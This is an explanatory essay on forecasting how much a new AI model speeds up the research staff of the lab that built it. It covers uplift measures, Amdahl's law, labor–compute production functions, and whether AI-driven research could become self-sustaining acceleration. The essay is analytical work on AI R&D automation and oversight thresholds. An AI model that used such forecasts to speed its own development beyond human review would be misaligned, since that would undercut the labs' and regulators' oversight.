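# Forecasting how much a next-generation AI model speeds up the researchers of the lab that built it

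## What a speedup forecast predicts

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use those models in their own research to write code, look for bugs and interpret results, so a better model can help build the next one. A speedup forecast estimates, before a new model comes into general use, how much more productive it will make the research staff of the lab that built it. Forecasters usually express this as a multiplier called uplift. People with an uplift of 1.5x get 50% more done than they would without AI.

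In February 2024, a user of LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about AI forecasting, asked how much GPT-5 would speed up the researchers at OpenAI. GPT-5, the successor to OpenAI's GPT-4, was still a year and a half away; OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) is dated August 7, 2025. A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on Bill Gates's podcast prompted the question. In the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman*, Altman says that "maybe we can speed up a programmer 3x" and adds that this is about what OpenAI sees. The episode came out in January 2024, but the two men had recorded most of it before OpenAI briefly dismissed Altman, as Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* notes. The LessWrong user also asked whether the 3x referred to public or internal tools, whether any published research supported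 it, and how much faster AI researchers were if programmers were three times as fast.

That last question has no single answer until the forecaster specifies four things: the quantity (hours saved, code written, or value produced), the staff who count, the comparison (no AI at all, or GPT-4), and the date (release day, or some months later, when people have learned to use the model). Altman's remark leaves most of these unspecified. He also switched from speed to effectiveness, and the two can differ widely. He first said that AI speeds a programmer up, then that a programmer who is three times more effective can think of "totally different things", much as the step from punch cards to higher-level languages changed what people programmed.

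### What research staff do all week

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which to test. Second, they design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Third, they run the experiments. Sometimes they only have to start a program, but a large training run has to be spread over many machines, and someone has to watch it for signs of failure and step in. Fourth, they analyze the results and use them to come up with new ideas. Throughout these stages, they also communicate through meetings, write-ups and reviews of colleagues' work.

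AI helps with some of these stages more than others. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps, have improved a lot within a few years. There is less evidence on the other stages. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But they find little data on how well AI can troubleshoot a training run, and they point out that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering.

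A speedup figure for programmers doesn't apply to researchers. Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast and leaves all other work unchanged. A researcher who used to spend half the week coding can now do the same tasks in two thirds of a week, with half a week for the other work and a sixth for the code. That is an uplift of 1.5x. A colleague who codes for a quarter of the week gets 1.2x. Even if coding took no time, the first researcher's uplift on the same tasks would be only 2x.

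### Four notions of uplift

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out four things that people may mean by a productivity gain in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He was reacting to a survey figure of 4x that Anthropic had published for its model Mythos Preview, where his own guess was about 1.55x, and part of his complaint was that nobody outside the company could tell which quantity the 4x described. His four notions are:

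- Serial labor acceleration: the factor by which everyone at the company would have to work faster, without AI, to be as useful as they are now with it. The extra speed applies to everything they do, meetings and thinking included.
- Parallel labor acceleration: the factor by which the company would have to grow, without AI, to be as useful as it is now. The imaginary newcomers have the same mix of skills and knowledge as the present staff.
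- Current work acceleration: how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI.
- Fraction of work done by AI: for example, the share of all lines of code that an AI wrote.

A hypothetical team of ten researchers shows how much these can differ. Each researcher works 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. Before AI, the team spent 200 hours on coding and 200 on other work. Then they get a coding agent that writes 90% of their code and makes coding four times as fast, but doesn't speed up the other work. They still split their time evenly, so each week they produce code that would once have taken 800 hours, along with 200 hours of other work.

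To compare the team's output before the agent and with it, let the value of the output be the square root of (code × other work), with both measured in hours of pre-AI labor. Under this rule, both kinds of work are necessary, but more of one can partly make up for less of the other. The team's weekly value was √(200 × 200) = 200 before the agent and is √(800 × 200) = 400 with it.

| Notion | Calculation | Result |
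| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial labor acceleration | At double speed without AI, the staff produce 400 hours' worth of each kind of work: value √(400 × 400) = 400 | 2x |
| Parallel labor acceleration | If output grows only with the square root of headcount, doubling it takes 40 people | 4x |
| Current work acceleration | Last week's output would take 800 + 200 = 1,000 hours by hand, against 400 | 2.5x |
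| Fraction of work done by AI | Nine lines of code in ten | 90% |

The rows differ only in the question. A reader who took the 90% to mean that people now do a tenth of the work might report a 10x speedup, which is five times the serial figure.

The parallel figure depends on how output is assumed to grow with headcount, and the square root is only one guess. If output instead grew with headcount to the power 0.7, 27 people would be enough, and the parallel figure would be 2.7x. There is much less doubt that output grows less than proportionally with headcount. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. Faster engineers would finish these rounds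 sooner, but extra engineers mostly wouldn't. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make the comparison easier to picture by asking the reverse question of how much less progress a lab would make if it had the same computing power but fewer researchers and much less working time.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post at Redwood Research objected that current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AI are close to useless, since both ignore that AI changes which work a company does. The commenter found the serial and parallel notions better but still not ideal, because people who merely worked faster would still write code by hand and would produce less of it than people with AI. For example, the invented team would produce 400 hours' worth of code and 400 of other work at double speed without AI, but it produces 800 and 200 with AI.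 Serial labor acceleration is hard to estimate because someone has to judge how much faster the team without AI would need to work for its mix of work to be as useful as the mix produced with AI. But a forecast of research speed needs that judgment about usefulness.

### Speed on tasks and the value of the work

The objection that AI changes which work people do has an exact form. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, separates three measures in a note on task substitution. Uplift on old tasks compares the time needed, without and with AI, for the tasks that people would do in a world without AI. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the tasks that they choose once they have it, so it is close to Greenblatt's current work acceleration. Uplift in value compares what the work is worth. Under some simplifying assumptions the three come in a fixed order:

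uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The original work took eight hours without AI and takes six with it, an uplift of 1.33x. The new output would have taken twelve hours without AI and takes eight with it, an uplift of 1.5x. Under the square-root rule for value, the true gain is 1.41x.

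The choice of measure hardly matters here, but the measures differ more as the speedup grows. When the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one, METR's three measures are 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x. For the invented team, they are 1.6x, 2x and 2.5x.

The old list of tasks understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of shifting time toward work that AI has made faster. The new list overstates the gain because it includes work that nobody would have done without AI. Economists have long known that the same two errors arise when they measure the cost of living by pricing either last year's shopping basket or this year's. This ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time to produce the most value. METR warns that the ordering can fail, or even reverse, when people misjudge their own speedup or use AI partly to learn.

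METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth far less than the time it would have taken without AI. Kwa (2026) gives some examples from METR, such as diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. A few such tasks can dominate a time comparison. METR's report on a survey of technical workers includes the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long, even though the work in the other nine tenths of the week went no faster than before and the website may hardly matter.

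Some developers in a METR experiment reported shifting their work in this way, attempting different types of tasks once they had AI agents and favoring those AI does well. METR (2026) acknowledges that time differences in the study may therefore misstate differences in value. People also give very different answers to the two kinds of question. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates the speedup for engineers at the leading labs at about 1.6x when the question is what general speedup they would accept in place of AI, and at perhaps 3x to 20x when it is how long their current work would take without AI. In METR's survey the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording.

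Counts of output need the same correction. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa converts this into researcher uplift with the formula U = M^β, where M is the multiple of code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Setting β to 0.5 gives the invented team's square-root rule, and with M = 8 the result is 2.83x. The formula treats every line as worth as much as a line from before 2025, which makes the estimate too high, and assumes AI helps only with coding, which probably makes it too low. Kwa settles on about 2.5x and reports that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

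People find questions about speed easier to answer than questions about value, and METR concedes that its value questions are less clear to respondents. Still, I see no good way to forecast research progress from a speed figure without estimating how much of the extra work was worth doing.

### Total, excess and incremental uplift

All the figures so far compare people who have AI with people who have none. But a lab that gets a new model already has an older one, which makes its speedup easier to misread. If staff had a total uplift of 1.5x with the old model and have 2.0x with the new one, their excess uplift, the part above one that AI adds, has doubled from 0.5 to 1.0. Their incremental uplift, which compares how much they get done with the new model and with the old one, is only 2.0 / 1.5 = 1.33x. "The new model doubled the benefit of AI" and "the new model made staff a third more productive"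 therefore describe the same change.

Excess uplift, which is uplift minus one, is convenient for trends because it is zero when AI is no help. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses the doubling time of excess uplift, and one of its estimates for the present is five months. At that pace, an uplift of 1.5x would grow to 2.0x after five months, 3.0x after ten and 5.0x after fifteen. The incremental uplift over each five months would rise from 1.33x to 1.5x and then to 1.67x.

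The February 2024 question shows how much depends on the starting point. If GPT-4 had really given OpenAI's researchers an uplift of 3x, a total of 3x with GPT-5 would have meant that the new model added nothing. If GPT-4 had given them 1.1x, the same total would have meant an incremental uplift of 2.7x, a large change in how the lab worked. A forecast for a successor model therefore needs an estimate for its predecessor, and errors in the two may or may not cancel. If staff overstate both totals by half, reporting 1.8x and 2.1x instead of 1.2x and 1.4x, the incremental uplift still comes out right at 1.17x. But the excess over 1x appears to have grown by less than 40% when it actually doubled.

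### Which staff, and on which day

Research engineers, who mostly build and run things, should gain more from a coding agent than scientists who mostly choose problems and interpret results, so a forecaster has to say whether "researchers" includes both. The average speedup for individuals can also differ from the speedup for the lab. If engineers finish their code four times as fast but then wait for a colleague to review it, the project speeds up by much less than 4x. Speedups also differ between labs. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic gains more than OpenAI, and OpenAI substantially more than Google DeepMind, partly because their models differ and partly because some organizations have adapted better.

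The speedup also depends on when it is measured, because people take time to adapt to a new model. Greenblatt thinks that the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 1.4x at the start of 2026 to 1.6x by April. He credits better models, better tools, wider use within the companies, and people who had learned which tasks to give to AI and had moved toward work that suits it. A measurement on release day would miss most of that learning, while one taken a year later would include it along with the effects of any newer models and tools. Release day is also an imprecise starting point, since a lab's own staff can use a model before the public does.

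A scorable version of the 2024 question might read: "Six months after OpenAI releases GPT-5, what is the serial labor acceleration of OpenAI's research scientists and engineers, compared with no AI? What is the ratio of that acceleration to the acceleration from the tools they had just before they got GPT-5?"

### Who wants the number

A lab has practical reasons to ask. Chan and colleagues note that companies may need to know whether human review keeps pace with AI-generated work, and whether to put more into safety research and oversight. Some have also tied safety assessments to the pace of research: Anthropic uses a doubling of overall AI progress as a threshold in its assessment of risks from automated research. (Staff uplift would have to be well above 2x to produce that, because progress also depends on computing power.)

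The same paper lists decisions for governments about what labs must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Since companies treat much of the relevant data as commercially sensitive, the paper suggests confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports the findings of an expert workshop on the automation of AI research. OpenAI has also written that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside the labs. It announced at the same time that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

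Outside forecasters want to know the speedup because it helps them estimate when AI might fully automate AI research. Greenblatt wrote at Redwood Research that if he believed Anthropic had a serial labor acceleration of 4x, his median estimate for when AI will fully automate coding would drop from four years away to about 1.3 years. A current work acceleration of 4x would not shorten his estimate, because he already thinks that engineers' present work might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI.

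## From faster staff to faster research

When a lab's researchers get twice as much done, the pace of discovery less than doubles. Some of their work takes as long as before, and most ideas need an experiment on the lab's computers, whose capacity doesn't grow when staff work faster. Amdahl's law describes how the work that hasn't sped up limits the staff's own speedup. Forecasters account for computing capacity by using production functions from economics, which relate output to several inputs.

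### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up, and the same arithmetic works for people. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The denominator is the time the work takes now, as a fraction of the time it used to take. Suppose coding is 40% of a team's work and becomes 5x faster. Work that took 100 hours now takes 60 + 40/5 = 68, so the team is 1.47x as fast. If coding took no time at all, the figure would be 1.67x.

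A better model can raise s, the speedup on work AI helps with, or f, the share of work it helps with, and the two affect the team's overall speed differently. Doubling the coding speed again, to 10x, only lifts the team from 1.47x to 1.56x. If the speed stays at 5x but AI helps with 60% of the work, the team reaches 1.92x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with one elasticity for how much research AI does per unit of computing power and another for how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. A forecaster should therefore ask both how much faster the successor model will write code and which new kinds of work the staff will hand to it.

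Kwa uses the limiting case in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He assumes that AI does its share, f, of the tasks so quickly that they never hold anyone up, which gives an uplift of 1/(1 − f). He guesses that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, for an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Under this formula, raising automation from 90% to 95% doubles the uplift from 10x to 20x.

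Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it gives the uplift on old tasks. For the invented team of ten, that uplift was 1.6x, although the value of their output doubled.

### Computing power as a second input

AI labs use most of their research computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that researchers have to test promising ideas at scale before the lab can rely on them.

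In his post at Redwood Research, Greenblatt combines the two inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies them together after raising each to a fixed power:

research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labor is the serial labor acceleration, compute is the computing power for experiments, and both are multiples of what the lab would have without AI. The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more labor yields about 0.55% more progress. They sum to one because Greenblatt assumes that people working X times as fast, with X times the experiment compute, would make progress X times as fast.

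If the staff become 4x as fast and compute stays the same, research progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55 = 2.14. This is still only the algorithmic part. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster staff do nothing to enlarge. Overall AI progress is then 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76 times as fast. (He rounds the two results to 2.15x and 1.75x.)

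For overall progress to double, the algorithmic part has to reach (2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.5x, which requires a serial labor acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55) = 5.3x. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x for Anthropic's staff in the spring of 2026 converts to 1.27x for research progress and 1.18x overall.

He isn't sure of the exponents and calls labor exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, the same 4x speeds up research by 2.64x and overall progress by 2.09x, and doubling overall progress takes 3.7x. With 0.3, the speedups are 1.52x and 1.34x, and doubling overall progress takes 21x.

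The two-thirds share is also open to question. The estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues collect include 3x, from an older study of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and 10x, from a 2026 estimate for the whole training process. Training compute has grown 4–5x a year. Because these factors multiply, each one's share of progress is proportional to its logarithm. Algorithms account for about 60% of progress if they improve 10x a year, but only 42% if they improve 3x. At 42%, a 4x acceleration makes overall progress 1.48x as fast, and doubling the overall pace takes about a 9x acceleration.

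Adding the two parts together also assumes that better algorithms help equally whatever the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence from one group, which estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. If that estimate is right, a lab whose staff sped up while its training runs stopped growing would get less from its discoveries than the formula implies.

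### When labor can't stand in for compute

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Under this function, making researchers 1,000x faster with no new computers would speed up research 45x, which is hard to believe if they would then spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases below about 30x.

A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function makes the ease of replacing one input with the other adjustable:

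research progress = (a × labor^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a is the elasticity of progress with respect to labor before anything has sped up. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When this elasticity is 1, the function reduces to Cobb-Douglas. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, so more of one input helps little without more of the other.

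With a labor share of 0.55 and a substitution elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes 1 / (0.55/labor + 0.45/compute). With compute held at one, this is Amdahl's law again, with compute as the part of the work that never gets faster. A 4x acceleration of labor gives 1.70x research progress, and no amount of labor gives more than 1/0.45 = 2.22x. Overall progress can't exceed 1.81x, so doubling it would require more compute, however good the AI.

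| Production function | Research progress from 4x serial labor | Overall AI progress from 4x | Serial labor acceleration needed for 2x overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor exponent 0.7 | 2.64x | 2.09x | 3.7x |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor exponent 0.55 | 2.14x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| Cobb-Douglas, labor exponent 0.3 | 1.52x | 1.34x | 21x |
| CES, labor share 0.55, substitution elasticity 0.87 | 2.07x | 1.71x | 5.9x |
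| CES, labor share 0.55, substitution elasticity 0.5 | 1.70x | 1.47x | Impossible |

The elasticity of 0.87 comes from the AI Futures Project, whose median estimate of ρ is −0.15. According to Kwa, the Project avoids Cobb-Douglas because it implies that a lab with fixed staff and infinite compute would make infinitely fast progress. Kwa thinks this is less absurd than it sounds. He also says the ratio of labor to compute changes too little over the period he models for the choice to matter much. At 4x, Cobb-Douglas and an elasticity of 0.87 do give nearly the same answer, but an elasticity of 0.5 gives a different one.

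The data don't yet show which of these cases holds. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted CES functions to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline version estimated that compute and labor are substitutes. When they accounted for the relevant experiments growing along with state-of-the-art models, they estimated that the two are complements. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and compute. They concede that this is expensive and suggest, as a cheap alternative, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

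### More hands and faster hands

Greenblatt's formula takes a serial gain, meaning people work faster. A parallel gain, meaning more people, speeds up research less because the extra people partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. The AI Futures Project's model converts a parallel gain to a serial one by taking its square root, so 4x the headcount is equivalent to 2x the speed. Entering 2x in Greenblatt's formula instead of 4x gives 1.46x research progress rather than 2.14x, and 1.31x overall.

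The square root can also be included in the exponent by halving it, so a serial exponent of 0.55 becomes a parallel exponent of 0.275. Kwa's range for labor's share, 0.12 to 0.35, is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's 0.55, though it looks far more pessimistic. Kwa's uplift is a parallel figure, and 0.275 is well within his range.

Labs' spending provides an independent check on the elasticity. A lab that gets the most research for its money will spend on each input in proportion to its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries, which implies an elasticity of about 0.33. This too is a parallel figure, since a lab that spends more on salaries mostly gets more people. The figure is rough because the estimate covers the development of particular models, not all of a lab's research. It also assumes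 that labs know how much each input contributes to their research.

Some direct evidence suggests that extra AI labor runs into the same problem. METR let agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, apparently because they had used up the easy ideas. People kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This evidence covers only one narrow task, and the agents' progress curve comes from a single run.

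### Ideas get harder to find

All of these multipliers describe the rate of progress at the moment the staff speed up. Greenblatt explicitly sets aside what happens next, as the lab uses up its better ideas sooner. Kwa includes it, using a model by the economist Charles Jones in which the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency S is

research effort / S^β

A larger β means that past discoveries make further ones harder. Kwa lets β range from 0.3 to 1.

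Suppose a lab's algorithms would otherwise keep improving threefold a year. AI then makes its staff 4x as fast, which multiplies research effort by 2.14, and the uplift stays constant from then on. Progress is 2.14x as fast on the first day. A year later it is 1.6x as fast if β is 0.3, and only 1.2x if β is 1. The lab keeps what it has gained, but if β is 1 it never gets more than about eight months ahead of where it would have been. Anyone forecasting a research progress multiplier therefore has to specify whether it measures the speed on a given day or the total progress over a year.

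### Anthropic's order-of-magnitude claim

In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the 4x uplift its staff reported for Mythos Preview sped up overall progress by less than 2x. Reaching 2x through staff productivity, it estimated, would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40x. Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that 40x serial labor acceleration would speed up progress by much more than 2x. He thinks an acceleration of about 5x is enough to reach 2x, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8x.

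Anthropic didn't publish the elasticity behind its estimate, but one can work out what it would have to be. If everything else in Greenblatt's calculation stays the same, then 40x labor has to produce 2.5x research progress, which requires a labor exponent of ln 2.5 / ln 40 = 0.25. That is less than half his central value and just below the lowest one he finds plausible. Other changes to his assumptions lead to about the same place:

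| Change to Greenblatt's assumptions | Uplift needed for 2x overall progress |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.3x |
| Labor exponent of 0.25 | 39x |
| Labor exponent of 0.33, and algorithms make up 42% of AI progress | 40x |
| Substitution elasticity of 0.55 | 50x |
| Uplift is parallel, converted by the square root | 28x |
| Two years of progress within one calendar year, with β = 0.3 | 9x |
| Two years of progress within one calendar year, with β = 1 | 37x |

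The last two rows matter because Anthropic describes its threshold as roughly two years of progress compressed into one, and cites diminishing returns as a reason why doubled productivity falls far short of doubled progress. Greenblatt's 5.3x only doubles the rate on the first day. To cover two years' ground in twelve months, the lab has to start much faster, since its lead makes every further step harder. (These rows assume that algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, and that uplift rises once and then stays constant.)

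So Greenblatt's objection is right if the 4x is a serial figure and the 2x is an instantaneous rate. Anthropic's number is defensible if the 4x is closer to a parallel figure, or if β is near 1. The system card doesn't settle which is the case. It contrasts uplift "on individual tasks" with the pace of research, which suggests that the 4x may compare how long current tasks take. That would make it neither a serial nor a parallel figure, and it would have to be converted before being used in any of these formulas. Greenblatt allows for something like this, and would accept the claim if it only meant that progress will double by the time a loosely worded survey returns 40x, but he wants Anthropic to say so.

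The weaker half of Anthropic's claim, that the present multiplier is below 2x, is much more likely to be true. Even if the 4x were a serial speedup, overall progress would speed up by more than 2x only if the labor exponent were near the top of Greenblatt's range.

### Whether faster research feeds on itself

Faster research also produces better models, which speed up the research again and work against the diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds one:

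return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms

They use 1 for the return to research, since algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both seem to have grown about 3x a year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to better algorithms. This is the slope of ECI against the logarithm of training compute, and it implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They found almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they solved for the value that would bring the product of the three to one, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point of ECI would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

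They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point, based on the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift, and Opus 4.8. If uplift rose from nothing to the reported 4x, it grew by 4^(1/16) = 1.09 per point. They consider the 4x very likely too high. It also applies only to staff, while research effort includes compute as well. Applying Greenblatt's exponent reduces 4x to 2.14x, or 4.9% per point. Applying it to his own guess of 1.55x gives 1.5% per point.

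The 15% threshold is about as uncertain as the 9%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, based on limited data. Those values would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%. If algorithms now improve 10x a year while research inputs still grow 3x, the threshold falls to 7%, below Cunningham and colleagues' 9%. In that case, their finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining depends mostly on the 4x being an overestimate.

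Another way to estimate the missing elasticity is to start from what labs spend on running AI for research. Older work on the tradeoff between training and running models implies that one more ECI point is worth as much as roughly 15–30% more AI workers of the same quality. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes to running models gives the effect on total research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, a lab would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running models. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share, though they think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. It may be changing quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

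An average over 16 points can also hide a rise in the later ones. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per unit of capability has been increasing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also describe how the loop could start and then stall. If AI improves only some of the algorithms used to train a model, the others increasingly limit the overall gain, much as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance can only become twice as good.

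In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

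## Extrapolating from the capability gains of earlier models

All of these conversions start from an uplift figure, which nobody can measure for a model that doesn't exist yet. One way to estimate it is to extend the trend of past models to predict how capable the successor will be, then apply a rule for how much uplift comes with that much capability. Most of the error in the forecast comes from the second step, because there is plenty of data for predicting capability but very little on how capability turns into uplift.

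### Two measures of capability

To measure a model's time horizon, METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It runs the model on them and fits a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a four-hour horizon will usually finish a one-hour task and usually fail at one that takes a person a week.

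Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the horizon, down from an earlier seven. In its examples, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. These figures imply a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's data on Mythos Preview, uses a doubling time of three months for the whole period since 2024. Over a year, a four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 8 and a three-month one by 16.

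METR considers estimates of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks of about that length and longer, including many that the model fails, but it has few that take a person several days. The estimate for a very capable model therefore depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve, and one more success or failure can change it a lot. METR could only say that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

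To compute the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI uses item response theory, which testing agencies also use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all the scores. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as other models link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, which would take it to about 168 or 169 six months later.

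The index has no fixed ceiling, but it too needs hard tests. When Anthropic calculated its own version for Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so its score had wide error bars.

### The bend at Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview scored well above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic measured the change in slope with a slope-ratio test. It kept only the models that had raised Anthropic's best score, split their history at one of them, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of one would mean steady progress. Anthropic ran the test with the split at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86x to 4.3x.

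*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two extremes. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The later slope in the second case covers only the 61 days between the release of Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview, so it depends as much on the announcement date as on the model's score. At 67.4 points a year, the gain over 61 days is about 11 points. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the ratio of the two slopes would have been about 2.9x.

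Extrapolations from a single model can go wrong quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the steepest slope to convert the two months into 8.6 months of normal progress, or 2.9 doublings of the time horizon. That would raise the horizon from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. But the same calculation gives only 35 hours with a four-month doubling time and a jump of about 8 points, which the author also reads off Anthropic's graph. METR's tasks can't distinguish the two estimates. If horizons kept doubling every month, five-year tasks would be within reach by the end of 2026, but the author thinks it more likely that Mythos Preview is an outlier.

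One model can land above a trend without changing the pace of later progress. The lab may have trained an unusually large model or found an improvement it can't repeat, or the model may happen to do well on the benchmarks in the index. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus. Greenblatt suspected that a bigger or better pretraining run was behind much of the gain. His guess at the size of the run, about 10^27 arithmetic operations, is close to the industry's long-run trend, though it could still be a big step for Anthropic.

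Anthropic attributes the bend to human research. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and concluded that AI had given them no significant help. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret, though it told its external reviewers more. Anthropic also points out that if AI did help to build Mythos Preview, the help came from earlier models. So the bend can't show how much Mythos Preview speeds up researchers, which is what a forecast of its uplift has to estimate. During the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than staff had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

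Later models' scores support the view that this was a one-time jump. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about one point above the old line. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it, equivalent to about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.8 was on the old line. Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, was above it by about as much as the larger Mythos models. Anthropic concluded in the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that Mythos Preview had shifted the whole line upward and that progress had since continued at the old rate.

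The old slope turned out to be the best guide to the gain over the next five months, but only when drawn from the new level. Nobody could have known this from the slope test in April, when a forecaster could have predicted a gain of 6.5 points from the old slope, or 12 or 28 points from the two new ones.

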